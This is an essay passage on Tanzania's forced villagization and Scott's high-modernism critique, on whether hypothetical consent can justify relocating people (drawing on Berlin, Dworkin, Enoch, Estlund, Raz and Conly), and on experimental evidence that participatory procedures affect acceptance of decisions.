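Nobody knows how many people moved. James Scott, the American political scientist who wrote *Seeing Like a State* (1998), gives a figure of at least 5 million. Makamu gives about 11 million in two years and 13 million in all, out of a population that the 1978 census put at 17.5 million. But he also cites 13 million as the official number of people living in registered villages at the start of 1977, and not all of them had necessarily moved there. Don Hassett's chapter in Abrahams's book describes Mchinga, a coastal trading centre dating from the mid-nineteenth century. In 1974 officials moved people into it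 from the surrounding hamlets, and Mchinga became two official villages. Its older residents would appear on the register without having moved. The higher counts probably include many people like them.

The effect of the forced moves on harvests is also hard to isolate. Hassett argues that people ended up further from their fields, trees and sometimes livestock, so the effect on production was "never positive, sometimes negative". Tanzania imported over 25,000 tons of maize in 1973 and spent 1,200 million shillings on food imports between March 1974 and September 1975. Coulson attributes the 1973 imports partly to drought and partly to lost production in places such as Ismani, where the government had already intervened. Most of the forced moves came later, so they cannot explain that year's shortage. They may well have made the next one worse, but nobody has separated their effect from those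 of drought and high world prices. Van Donge is wary of blaming a national decline in farming on any central policy, because regional figures show that areas responded very differently.

In surveys from 2008 to 2012, Makamu compared villages that the operation had created with nearby villages. Landowners in the created villages were about ten percentage points more likely to be able to sell their land or borrow against it, perhaps because the government had allocated them plots of their own. Crop yields did not differ substantially. Officials chose where to put the villages, so the comparison is not an experiment, but it suggests that neither the harm to farming nor the hoped-for gain in output lasted.

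### Scott's explanation and its critics

Scott counts villagization among several large schemes that he thinks failed for similar reasons. He calls the outlook behind them high modernism, which *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) summarises as the effort to order society through science and theory and to remake the present according to theories of the future. In Scott's account, a government starts with a simplified picture of its people, because officials can count, tax and supply households along a road much more easily than households scattered over hills. It then rearranges the countryside to match the picture. Knowledge that the picture left out, such as which field still holds water in a dry year, becomes useless. People who could refuse would stop the plan at this point, but an authoritarian government can carry on if it faces no strong independent organisations.

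Much of what happened in Tanzania fits this account. Officials wanted the new villages along main roads. In Karagwe, Coulson writes, the roads ran along the hilltops, so people had to leave the fertile valleys where they farmed, while in nearby Kibondo they had to leave fertile hills for a road through the valley. In Mwanza, builders put houses on the best cotton land. The article in Awaaz Magazine lists similar mistakes in routine farming advice. Staff told farmers to plant cotton early, when they needed to plant the maize they ate, and recommended fertiliser for soil too acidic for it to work. On Ukara, an island in Lake Victoria, farmers had developed irrigation, manuring and erosion walls with little or no official help, and supported 537 people per square mile. TANU also reduced villagers' power to refuse when it banned the Ruvuma Development Association in 1969, one of the few organisations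 through which they might have opposed the plan. The association dated from the spontaneous settlements and had inspired many of Nyerere's own ideas.

Lal (2012), Scott's main critic on Tanzania, objects in *Self-Reliance and the State* that he attributes villagization to "something generic" about modern states that pursue development. She argues that this leaves out ideology, history and villagers' own experience. She interviewed elderly people in Mtwara and studied what Nyerere's government meant by self-reliance. The government expected villages to manage on their own but also promised them schools, clinics and water. Villagers could therefore want part of what it offered and object to the rest, which is easy to miss in an account of a state imposing order on its subjects.

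Other scholars think the state was too weak. Abrahams cites Göran Hyden, who described a struggle "to capture the peasantry". On Hyden's account, farmers who grew their own food could avoid the government's demands, so officials had little power over them. Lal rejects the choice between a strong state and a weak one, and the record supports her, since the government moved millions of people in about two years but then could not get them to work a common field.

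Haste is another explanation. Nyerere gave officials until the end of 1976, but by October 1974 Mwanza's leaders had announced that more than a million people in their region had already moved. A slower campaign might have exposed the bad sites after the first few villages. But the government could move people that fast only because so few could refuse, so haste adds detail to Scott's account more than it competes with it. Drought is a competing explanation for the food shortage, but it cannot explain why officials put farmers on hilltops or why so few people had joined when it was voluntary.

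### What one refusal should do to a planner's confidence

An invented example shows how much a planner can learn from refusal. Suppose he is 80% sure that a scheme suits farmers, meaning that it fits their informed preferences. He expects 30% of farmers to refuse a scheme that suits them, because they distrust officials or have not yet seen the benefit, and 95% to refuse one that does not. He asks one farmer, who says no.

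In 100 situations like this, the scheme would suit farmers in 80, and the farmer would refuse in 24 of those. It would not suit them in the other 20, and the farmer would refuse in 19. That makes 43 refusals, of which 24 involve a suitable scheme. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum:

P(suits | refusal) = (0.80 × 0.30) / (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.43 ≈ 0.56

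One refusal should therefore lower his confidence from 80% to about 56%. The result depends heavily on how often he thinks farmers refuse things that are good for them:

| Refusals he expects if the scheme suits farmers | Refusals he expects if it does not | Confidence after one refusal | Confidence after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 95% | 56% | 11% |
| 70% | 95% | 75% | 62% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

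The planner in the last row attributes every refusal to ignorance. He thinks farmers would refuse a good scheme as often as a bad one, so he learns nothing from their refusals. Nyerere came close to this when he blamed the slow growth of ujamaa villages on stubborn and ignorant peasants. Field staff said the peasants were lazy, which could also explain any refusal.

A planner who assumes that farmers refuse good ideas 95% of the time can check this against what they have done before, which around Lake Victoria contradicts it. After a market for hedge sisal opened in 1949, farmers there took up the crop against the wishes of their chiefs and the agricultural staff. Within a year it earned them almost as much as cotton, which officials had been promoting for over thirty years.

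The last column of the table assumes that the three farmers decide independently. If they are all following the same politician, their refusals are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Lennox-Boyd was in effect making this argument when he blamed the Uluguru riot on a feud. The argument might have justified losing less confidence in the terraces, but he should still have lost some, because he had conceded that the works were unpopular.

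A refusal is also weaker evidence when farmers are refusing an order rather than an offer. If farmers resent being told how to farm, as Coulson thought they did, many will resist even a useful rule, which puts the planner closer to the middle row than the first. He would learn more by offering the same terraces without the threat of jail.

Compulsion weakens the evidence from acceptance even more. In the original example, 70% of farmers would accept a scheme that suited them and only 5% would accept one that did not, so a single free acceptance should raise the planner's confidence from 80% to 98%. If fines and burnt roofs raise acceptance to 95% for a good scheme and 90% for a bad one, an acceptance raises his confidence only to 81%. The government could therefore learn very little from the millions of names on the village registers of 1977 about whether people wanted to live there.

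### Wrong facts and different values

A farmer who refuses a scheme may dispute the planner's facts or may want something else, and the planner cannot tell which from the refusal itself. The planner needs to know, because trials can settle only a disagreement about facts.

In the Ulugurus, the factual questions were whether bench terraces would hold the soil on those slopes and whether crops would grow as well on them. Planners could have answered both within a few seasons with demonstration plots. Even if the plots had shown that the terraces worked perfectly, a farmer could still have preferred to spend the season growing food, or have objected to digging for the sake of sisal plantations downstream. The rule against planting trees was based on a view about who should have the use of land, which more soil science would not have shown to be mistaken.

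The two kinds of disagreement were easy to confuse because officials had the power to decide which claims counted as knowledge. *Discourses on land degradation in the Uluguru mountains, Tanzania* (1996) compares the accounts that colonial administrators, scientists and local people gave of the damage, and examines how power made some of them authoritative. It also argues that scientific reality is socially constructed. That goes too far if it means the erosion was a matter of opinion, since Van Donge found its effects in the 1980s. But officials presented both their finding that the slopes were eroding and their decision to require terracing as expertise.

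Villagization mixed questions of fact and value in the same way. Whether a hilltop could grow as much as the valley below was a question of fact, and the farmers who worked the valley knew the answer. But families with different needs could reasonably disagree about how much farther they would walk to their fields to have a school nearby, because that was a question of value. Lawi (2007), in *Operation Vijiji and Local Ecological Consciousness*, studies eastern Iraqwland, in the north, where people understood the campaign partly through their own beliefs about the cosmos and the land. He argues that explanations of its failure have focused on tangible causes and neglected concerns like these. An official could dismiss such beliefs as factual errors, and some may have been. But a person can stay attached to a place even after all her mistaken beliefs about it are corrected. Officials who ignore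 that attachment when estimating her informed preference are estimating what they would want in her position.

A later project in the Ulugurus shows what planners can learn when people can refuse without penalty. Sokoine University, whose campus lies below the slopes, began it in 1991, partly because gullies were threatening its own buildings. Rutatora and colleagues, who taught there, describe farmers from two villages surveying the damage with the scientists and deciding what to do first. The farmers could choose between two ways of building an earth bank along the contour, and they started with the easier one, which throws the soil downhill, although the project's staff considered the other more effective. Thirty-two farmers built about seven kilometres of banks in total, a modest result in villages of some 4,000 people, and the seminars drew only a small proportion of the villagers.

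The project also raised 800,000 tree seedlings of many species. Farmers in the project area planted over 130,000 of them, mostly *Grevillea*, and people elsewhere on the mountains took the rest. The staff learned from an evaluation that these farmers had collected fewer of the other species because most preferred *Grevillea*. They liked eucalyptus less because it left less water for their crops. Under the rules of 1945, the same farmers might have planted whatever the officials handed out to avoid a fine, and the officials could have recorded every tree as evidence of support.

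## Whether hypothetical consent gives a right to rule

Suppose forty households live below a steep slope, and geologists put the chance of a deadly landslide at 1% a year, or about 26% over thirty years. The government has built sound houses on safe ground five kilometres away and offers them free. Most residents refuse to go. They are all adults and a slide would hurt nobody else, so the government cannot say that it is protecting other people. It does have a careful estimate that seven in ten of them would agree to move if they fully understood the risk. An official might argue from this estimate as follows:

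1. If the residents had the facts and thought them through, they would agree to move.
2. Moving them therefore respects their will.
3. An authority that respects people's will does not need their actual consent.
4. So the government may move them without it.

Even if every step of the argument held, the government would have permission to move people, which is less than a right to rule them. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2005) defines authority as the moral power to require action, so that a person must do something because the authority told her to. Permission and authority can each exist without the other. A rescuer may be allowed to drag a man out of a landslide's path even though the man has no duty to obey him, and an official may be entitled to order people out of their houses but not to carry them out.

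### What counts as informed

To say what a person would want "if informed", we must first choose the hypothetical conditions, and different conditions can give opposite answers. Enoch shows this with patients who need a blood transfusion. One is terrified of needles. He would refuse the transfusion if he were awake but accept it if he were rational, because he would no longer have the fear. Another patient refuses blood because she is a committed Christian Scientist. Suppose she would give up her religion if she were fully rational, and so would accept the transfusion too. Enoch thinks overriding her faith is obviously morally different from overriding his fear, and we miss that difference if we ask only what each patient would rationally want.

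In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton makes a well-known attempt to choose the right conditions. He asks what a fully informed and rational version of you would want for you as you are now. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a version of him who knew this would want the real Lonnie to drink clear liquids. Railton treats the informed self as an adviser because the two selves have different needs. For example, someone who knows every street in a city doesn't need a map, but would want his lost self to have one.

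David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no adviser could hold all the relevant knowledge at once. To compare two lives, the adviser has to know what each is like to live, and what a life is like can depend partly on the person never having known anything else. An adviser who remembers ten years in a city flat cannot see the slope as a woman who has never left it does. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), doubted that the adviser would still be the same sort of person. So much knowledge could change her character, and then the real woman might have no reason to accept her opinion.

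These objections weaken the official's claim less than they weaken a full theory of a person's good, because a resident can learn the odds of a landslide without becoming someone else. The objections are much more serious for Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, which would idealise people far more. But the less an official idealises residents, the easier it is to talk to them instead of predicting what they would want.

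A well-informed version of a person, advising her real self, might also have views about how others should act on that advice. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil in which an absent colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking. A well-informed version of a resident could likewise want her to move but not want anyone to force her. The government has estimated only whether she would agree to move.

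### The self that supposedly agreed

If the prediction is right, an authority may claim that the residents already agree, deep down. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), first given as a lecture at Oxford in 1958, traces how this kind of thinking can lead rulers to dismiss people's actual objections. Berlin began with the harmless wish to be one's own master. Someone who gives in to a craving may feel that it has mastered her, and come to think of herself as two selves, one that reasons and ought to be in charge and another that needs discipline. A ruler can then decide that her reasoning self wants whatever he considers reasonable. He can even identify that self with a nation, a church or a class, and dismiss her protests as coming from the other self.

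Berlin accepted that coercing people is sometimes justifiable when it serves a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. He objected to the further claim that they have therefore chosen the goal and are not being coerced, which he called a "monstrous impersonation". Officials who admit to coercion have to show that the benefit is worth the loss of freedom. If they believe instead that people's true selves have agreed, they see no loss to justify.

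By this standard Nyerere was at least candid in 1973, when he announced that living in villages was compulsory.

### A contract nobody signed

The official could stop talking about true selves and claim only that a predicted yes is a weaker kind of consent. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin, who wrote about seat belts) rejected even this claim in *The Original Position* (1973), arguing that a hypothetical contract is not a weaker form of a real one but "no contract at all". He was responding to John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents or tastes.

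A person's signature on a real contract is a reason to hold her to it, even if she misjudged her own interests. If she merely would have signed, the only reasons to hold her to it are those that would have persuaded her to sign. In Ronald Dworkin's example, two people playing poker discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One suggests throwing the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player can say, "You would have agreed to this if we had discussed it before the game," and may well be right. But this is only a way of arguing that the proposal is fair. If the second player can show that it is unfair, no promise binds him to accept it.

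Another of his examples concerns a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned it was valuable. A court could not fairly make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. The example works well against Rawls, whose imagined contractors know less than real people do, but the official's imagined residents know more. In a reversed example that fits the official's case, the owner refuses $100 for a worthless painting because he believes it is a masterpiece, though he would accept if he knew the truth. The buyer still may not take the painting without his agreement, even if he leaves the $100.

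Ronald Dworkin made an exception to his view that hypothetical consent does not bind, for an unconscious patient who would have agreed to a transfusion. The patient already favoured the treatment when the doctor had to decide, so he loses nothing by not being asked. The exception does not cover the people on the slope, because they are awake and have already answered.

Enoch restates the objection as a chain of reasons. Suppose a doctor may give a patient a transfusion because she would consent, and she would consent because she wants to live. Then the doctor may give it because she wants to live, and her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the justification. Enoch accepts the chain but rejects this conclusion. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Different physical structures can make a substance dissolve in water, and a biologist may only need to know that it dissolves.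 Similarly, the patient might consent because she fears death, feels a duty to her family or wants to finish a philosophy paper, but the doctor only needs to know that she would consent.

This reply is weaker when the appeal is to what the person would accept if rational, because, as Simmons argued, that appeal amounts to saying that the arrangement is good. The official makes the same claim whenever he explains a refusal by calling it irrational.

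### When a likely yes is enough

Enoch thinks a hypothetical version of something can replace the real thing only if it serves the purpose we wanted the real thing for. Hypothetical water, for example, is useless to a thirsty person. So he asks why we want actual consent, and finds two concerns that are usually grouped together as autonomy. He calls one non-alienation, which means that people live by their own deep commitments. The other is sovereignty, which means that some decisions are theirs to make, whether or not they decide well.

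Non-alienation explains the difference between the patients. The man who fears needles may wish he didn't, so a transfusion while he is unconscious goes against a desire he does not endorse. The Christian Scientist identifies with her faith, and giving her blood would be a kind of assault on her self. Enoch thinks the difference would remain even if she were happy about the transfusion afterwards. Hypothetical consent is useful here because it can help show which commitments a person really holds.

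Sovereignty, by contrast, depends on what a person actually decides. Enoch imagines his daughter keeping the salt from him at dinner because she worries about his health. He understands the risk, insists that it is his body and his life, and asks for the salt. None of his deep commitments depends on salting his food, yet she wrongs him if she keeps refusing. It doesn't matter that he would have chosen differently in other circumstances, because the decision is his and he has made it.

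The traveller on his way to the unstable bridge raises little difficulty on either count. He presumably wants to reach the other side alive and has not decided to risk his life on an unsafe bridge, so holding him back fits his commitments. The restraint can also be brief, because in Enoch's version the two people may not share a language and an interpreter is on the way. Once the traveller understands the danger, he can make up his own mind, and the bystander needs a new justification for holding him. By contrast, the official and the government in the light bulb case have had plenty of time to explain.

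Enoch argues that sovereignty matters a great deal in politics because people want a say in decisions about them. A dictatorship that governed in line with everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. He therefore calls hypothetical-consent accounts of political authority "hopeless", although he defends hypothetical consent in cases involving hospitals and bridges. His argument allows authority to come from another source, such as a fair election. The official on the slope might have that kind of authority, in which case he would not need to predict what the residents would want.

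### When a refusal does not count

Estlund starts from what people ought to agree to rather than what they would want. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells a passenger named Joe that she needs him to do as she says so that they can help the injured. Joe refuses. If nobody can have authority over him without his consent, he has escaped hers by behaving despicably, which Estlund finds implausible. We already accept that consent given under threat is void, and Estlund asks why refusal should always be valid, however wrong it is. On his view, which he calls normative consent, Joe's refusal is void because it is wrong, and Joe has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed.

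Joe still has a duty to obey the flight attendant when she makes some kinds of mistakes. If she sends him for bandages when it would be wiser to secure fresh water first, he should normally still get the bandages. Estlund thinks a state that collects taxes for national defence could have similar authority if it made a competent effort to share the burden fairly. Citizens might owe the tax even if the state had set their share slightly too high.

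But many wrongful refusals remain valid. If a friend has lent you his car several times and you refuse to lend him yours for no good reason, you behave badly, but he may not take it. Nobody may have sex with a person who refuses, whatever that person had promised. But if a roommate never lets you play the stereo, her refusals eventually stop counting. Estlund admits that he does not know exactly what separates valid refusals from void ones. He points out that voiding Joe's refusal only gives Joe a duty and does not permit the flight attendant to grab him or take his belongings.

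Enoch thinks this theory is especially vulnerable to the chain objection. The injured passengers make it wrong for Joe to refuse, so perhaps they are also the reason he must obey, and the consent he should have given adds nothing. Estlund anticipates the objection with the example of a driver who asks a passenger to follow reasonable requests about looking after the car. The passenger can see that it would be wrong to refuse even if she believes the driver has no authority over her yet. The example does show that whether someone should accept an authority is a separate question from whether she is already under it, but it is less clear that she is under the authority because she should accept it.

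Informed preferences hardly matter on this view. Joe might know every relevant fact and still not want to help. An official who relied on this view would have to show that residents wrong someone by rejecting his authority, which is hard when only the residents are at risk.

### Obeying as a way of doing better

In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), the philosopher Joseph Raz asked what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority helps people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out its conditions. Trying to follow the authority's directives must help a person act on the reasons that apply to her better than she otherwise would. The authority must also base its directives on an honest attempt to weigh those reasons. For instance, a patient will usually do better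 by following a pharmacist's dosage than by working out a dose himself.

Raz added that an authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. He thought people's ability to shape their own lives through projects and relationships was valuable, and that this sometimes gives them reason to choose for themselves even when someone else would choose better. A matchmaker might pick better husbands than most women do and still have no authority over whom anyone marries.

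Kirby explains that Raz gave consent only a small role. It expresses an attitude toward an authority and can decide marginal cases, but it usually cannot justify an authority that fails the other conditions. A person's reasons also do not generally depend on what she believes or wants, so the official would have to show that moving is the better course for her. A forecast of her agreement would at most be evidence of that.

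Raz also held that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Kirby finds a tension in this requirement. If authority requires people to reliably believe in it, those who obey still rely on their own judgement, but the government has no authority over anyone who mistakenly doubts it. If authority does not require this belief, the government keeps its authority over the doubters, but they can no longer be described as following their own judgement when they submit. The official faces this difficulty with residents who distrust the government's geologists. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, goes further and argues that doing better by obeying is an inadequate test for political authorities, because a government could pass it without giving anyone a say.

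### Coercion without the appeal to consent

Sarah Conly's *Against Autonomy* (2013) defends forcing people for their own good without claiming that they have agreed to it. She draws on psychological research showing that people misjudge risks and neglect the future in predictable ways, and so fail to get what they want. When warnings are not enough, she thinks the state should sometimes remove the option, for example by banning cigarettes. She requires that the activity work against people's own long-term aims, and that the measure be effective, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be the most efficient way to prevent the activity.

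Conly openly calls this coercion, so neither Berlin's charge of impersonation nor Ronald Dworkin's point about contracts applies to her argument. But she still has to know what people's aims are. A ban that suits most smokers also binds those who would knowingly accept a shorter life for the pleasure, and officials can't easily tell them apart. Anyone who thinks Enoch should get his salt will also object that Conly treats overriding a person's sovereignty as a drawback at most, when sovereignty ought to settle the matter. She could answer that most of us already live with seat-belt laws without feeling diminished by them. That is a fair reply about seat belts, but people care far more about where they live.

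### Two people on the slope

Two residents might refuse to move for different reasons. Tomas wants above all to live to an old age, but he thinks the geologists are wrong because the slope held for his father and grandfather. Maria accepts the geologists' figures but would rather run the risk than leave her orchard and her family's graves. None of these philosophers discusses such a village, so the verdicts below are inferences from their views.

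| View | Tomas | Maria |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin | Force might be justified, but it would be coercion | The same, and nobody may claim that she chose to go |
| Ronald Dworkin | His likely agreement adds nothing to the case for safety | She would not agree even if informed |
| Railton | Moving is probably good for him, which does not settle whether to force him | Staying may be good for her |
| Enoch | Hold him back only if there is no time to explain | Leave her where she is |
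| Estlund | No duty to go unless refusing the government's authority wrongs someone, and no permission to carry him off | The same |
| Raz | He has reason to heed the geologists, but where to live is probably his to decide | It is hers to decide |
| Conly | Force him if milder means fail and the benefit exceeds the cost | Do not force her if staying serves her long-term aims |

Conly is the most willing to let the government move Tomas, and her argument does not rest on hypothetical consent. The estimate that seven in ten residents would agree if informed does not change any of the verdicts on Maria, who is among the three in ten who would not. It is some evidence that Tomas would agree, but officials can find out by taking him to see the cracks in the hillside.

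The verdicts change if heavy rain starts the slope moving tonight. A rescuer who finds Tomas asleep is then much like the bystander at the bridge. If rescuers have to stay in danger for as long as anyone remains, it may be wrong to refuse the fire chief's orders, and on Estlund's view a wrongful refusal might not release anyone from the duty to obey. Raz's conditions are also easier to meet, because the chief knows which road is open and forty households don't have time to work it out separately. But this supports evacuating people only for a night or a week. When the rain stops, Tomas and Maria can speak for themselves again, and the government cannot use the emergency to keep them in the new houses.

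### Having the right and being obeyed

Even if the fire chief has the right to order everyone out, the residents may block the road, perhaps because the last two alarms were false. He would then have normative legitimacy but little perceived legitimacy. The reverse is also possible. A mining company that wants the land might send a well-loved priest to tell the residents that God wishes them to leave. They might leave willingly, although neither the priest nor the company has any right to move them.

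Some philosophers require that somebody be able to recognise a legitimate decision. *Political Legitimacy as Grounded in the Wills of Citizens* (Prendergast, 2023) describes an example from Fabienne Peter in which Parliament keeps the United Kingdom in the European Union through a series of haphazard decisions, and people who voted to leave protest widely. In the example, staying is the right decision, but nobody is in a position to know it. Peter denies that being right is enough to make the decision legitimate. Legitimacy is supposed to settle what to do, and it cannot do that if nobody has access to what makes a decision legitimate.

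Peter's requirement is weak because it takes only one citizen who knows what ought to be done. A decision that follows that person's well-founded beliefs can be legitimate even if many citizens disagree. But Prendergast reports that Peter thinks nobody is in that position for most political decisions, and legitimacy then depends on how well the decision deals with citizens' conflicting wills. The geologists know more than Maria about the slope, but that doesn't mean they know better than she does how much risk her orchard is worth.

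Even a planner who met Peter's standard could face a village that hated him. His being right would give the residents no visible reason to trust him, and they would judge him partly on what they could see, such as whether he had listened to them before deciding.

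## How the way a decision is made affects its acceptance

Officials may consult people before relocating them and still go ahead with the relocation. Historical cases rarely show whether the consultation made the relocation easier to accept, because authorities that consult people tend to adopt different policies from those that don't. A cleaner test gives two groups the same outcome but varies how the decision is made.

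Much of the interest in such tests comes from the American psychologist Tom Tyler. *The relationship between political procedural justice and attitudes toward the political system* (Gulevich, Borovikova and Rodionova, 2024) lists the four norms by which he thinks people judge a procedure. Voice means that the people a decision affects can take part in making it. Neutrality means that the decision-maker is honest and unprejudiced, respect means treating people politely, and trustworthiness means taking their interests into account. Tyler expects people to see an authority that follows these norms as more legitimate, and therefore to comply more willingly even when a decision goes against them. This would be very useful to governments, because they can treat people fairly even when they cannot give everybody what they want.

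Gulevich and her co-authors pooled 118 measurements from surveys and experiments with 50,814 respondents. The average correlation between thinking that a political authority acts fairly and having a favourable attitude to it or its decisions was 0.43, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was higher for attitudes to institutions and the political system (0.51) than for attitudes to particular rules and decisions (0.40), and about as high under authoritarian governments as in democracies. But the results varied greatly between studies, and someone who likes a government for other reasons will probably also call its procedures fair. The studies measured attitudes such as trust and approval, so the figures are little evidence of whether people obeyed.

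### Forty-nine villages in Indonesia

In *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, Benjamin Olken (2010) randomly assigned decision procedures to 49 villages, so that differences in the results could be attributed to the procedure. The villages were part of a national programme, funded by a World Bank loan, that paid for small works such as roads and wells. Each village proposed two projects, a general one and one chosen only by women. In both groups of villages, small meetings in each hamlet first drew up the list of candidate projects.

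In 32 villages, representatives then picked the projects at village meetings. These villages averaged 2,200 inhabitants, but a typical meeting drew about 48 people, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or delegates. The other 17 villages held a plebiscite. Every adult could vote for the general project, and every woman for the women's project, on ballots with a picture of each option. Turnout averaged 79%, and roughly twenty times as many people voted as attended the meetings.

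The villages chose similar kinds of general projects whether they decided by plebiscite or by meeting. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices by plebiscite and 61% by meeting, and irrigation made up 24% and 19%. The women's projects differed more, but not by a statistically significant amount.

Olken's team then interviewed five people in each village. Those in plebiscite villages were 21 percentage points more likely to say the project matched their wishes at least somewhat, 18 points more likely to expect some benefit from it, and 13 points more likely to be satisfied with the programme. The table gives the average effects. Answers to the first four questions are scored from 0 to 100, and the other effects are in percentage points. The last column shows the effects after Olken adjusted for the project's type and location and whether it was the one the respondent preferred.

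| Question | Effect of the plebiscite | Effect allowing for the project chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Did the project match your wishes? | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Will it benefit you personally? | +12.6 | +8.5 |
| Was the choice fair? | +6.0 | +4.9 |
| Are you satisfied with the programme? | +10.3 | +8.7 |
| Will you use the project? | +10.6 | +8.1 |
| Will you contribute labour? | +15.5 | +10.7 |
| Will you contribute anything at all? | +16.8 | +10.2 |

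The last column matters because the projects were less alike than their types suggest. Villagers told Olken that they would rather have their second-choice project in their own hamlet than their favourite in another, and the plebiscites did change where some projects went. General projects went more often to central, less populous hamlets. Women's projects went more often to poor ones, and J-PAL's *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods in Indonesia* puts the increase for the poorest hamlet at 14 percentage points. Differences in the projects seem to explain about two-fifths of the extra willingness to contribute, but much less of the rise in satisfaction and perceived fairness.

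Comparing men and women gives better evidence that voting itself made the difference. Both could vote on the general project, and both were happier with it in plebiscite villages. Only women could vote on the women's project, and only they were clearly happier with it there.

Private deals are another possible explanation. People in plebiscite villages were 34 percentage points more likely to report that someone had lobbied them. One village head persuaded a hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to seek a road for the first hamlet later. Such promises could please people as much as voting does. Olken found almost no sign of gifts or campaign parties, but he could not rule out promises.

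The plebiscites made people more satisfied with the programme but did not raise their opinion of those in charge. Approval of the village head and of Indonesia's president was about the same in both groups. The effect on perceived fairness was about 13 points in villages near the bottom of the range of household spending and zero in those near the top. Olken finished interviewing before construction began, so he could not measure how many of the people who said they would help with the work actually did.

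### Voting for a fine

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. They put 276 students at Brown University into groups of four to play a game in pairs, for points worth two cents each. In every round a player either cooperated or defected, and earned:

| Your choice | If your partner cooperates | If your partner defects |
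|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting always pays more, although both players would be better off if both cooperated. The fine takes 12 points from anyone who defects against a cooperator. Cooperating then becomes the better choice, but only for a player who is nearly sure of her partner. If p is the probability that the partner cooperates, she needs

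50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 30/32, or about 94%. The fine therefore works well only if people expect it to work on others.

After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to adopt the fine. The computer then determined at random whether the vote would count. If it didn't count, the computer chose at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether they faced the fine and whether that resulted from the vote or the computer's random choice, and then played ten more rounds.

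This design solves a problem that spoils simpler comparisons. Groups that vote for a fine contain more people who favour it, and those people may be more cooperative anyway. Because the computer sometimes overrode the vote, the researchers could compare people who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, but had got it by different routes. These are the shares who cooperated in the first round with the fine:

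| Own vote | Group's vote brought in the fine | Computer imposed the fine |
|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |
| Everyone | 72% | 50% |

Supporters of the fine cooperated much less when the computer had imposed it, even though they got the rule they wanted either way. When there was no fine, who had decided made no difference to their cooperation.

In groups whose votes were counted, cooperation was 55 percentage points higher with the fine than without it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of those points to the kind of people in the groups that adopted the fine, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group choosing it. On these figures, a government that tested such a rule by imposing it would underestimate how well the rule would work if people adopted it themselves.

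At first, opponents of the fine reacted no better when they lost a vote than when a computer overruled them. A few rounds later, they cooperated more in groups that had adopted the fine by vote, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated, but the difference then faded. In at least one later laboratory experiment, by contrast, the response was strongest among people who had not wanted the change, so it is unclear whether a vote mainly encourages the winners or also wins over the losers.

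A vote also reveals what other people want. To test whether this alone could explain the effect, the researchers ran further sessions with 148 students in which the computer imposed the fine but told some groups that at least two of their four members had voted for it. Supporters who heard this cooperated 62.5% of the time in the first round, still well short of 82%. The researchers estimate that information accounts for only about a fifth of the effect. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to an authority that truthfully announces "many of you want this" and then imposes it without counting the votes.

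The effect may depend on whether people's payoffs are tied to what others do. *The Democracy Effect*, a later working paper, confirmed the effect in the original data with a different statistical method. But the effect did not appear in another experiment the paper reports, in which people did a real task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. If that holds more widely, a vote should help most with something like a village's common field, which is worth working only if the neighbours work it too. It should help less with a rule about light bulbs, since an efficient bulb saves its owner money whatever the neighbours buy.

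### Getting the preferred outcome

Both of those studies compared procedures while holding the outcome as steady as possible. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019) varied both procedure and outcome to see which mattered more. It reports 27 experiments in Sweden. In most of them, people said what they would prefer and then read about a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools. The researchers randomly varied which way the decision went and whether voters, politicians or experts had made it. In the other experiments, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and had to give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a class celebration. Everyone then rated how fair the process was and how willing they were to accept the decision.

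One experiment used 312 travellers at Gothenburg's central station and compared a local referendum with a decision by experts. On scales from 0 to 1, the referendum raised perceived fairness by 0.285, and each unit of perceived fairness raised acceptance by 0.378. Getting the preferred outcome also raised perceived fairness, by 0.196, and it raised acceptance directly by a further 0.323. The total effects on acceptance are:

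Referendum: 0.285 × 0.378 − 0.011 ≈ 0.10

Preferred outcome: 0.196 × 0.378 + 0.323 ≈ 0.40

The referendum's direct effect, the small negative number, was indistinguishable from zero. In this experiment, getting one's way mattered four times as much as having a referendum. Across all 27 experiments, getting one's way generally mattered at least twice as much as the procedure, which had a statistically significant total effect on acceptance in only 7. In 25 of the 27, people who got what they wanted also thought the process fairer. That weakens Tyler's account, because some of the correlation between fairness and approval must come from people approving of procedures that gave them what they wanted.

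In some of the classes that voted on the money, the experimenters favoured the losing side and made everyone vote again. Acceptance was 0.135 lower in those classes than in classes where the first vote stood, one of the larger procedural effects. Pupils seem to have minded interference with a vote more than most differences between ordinary procedures.

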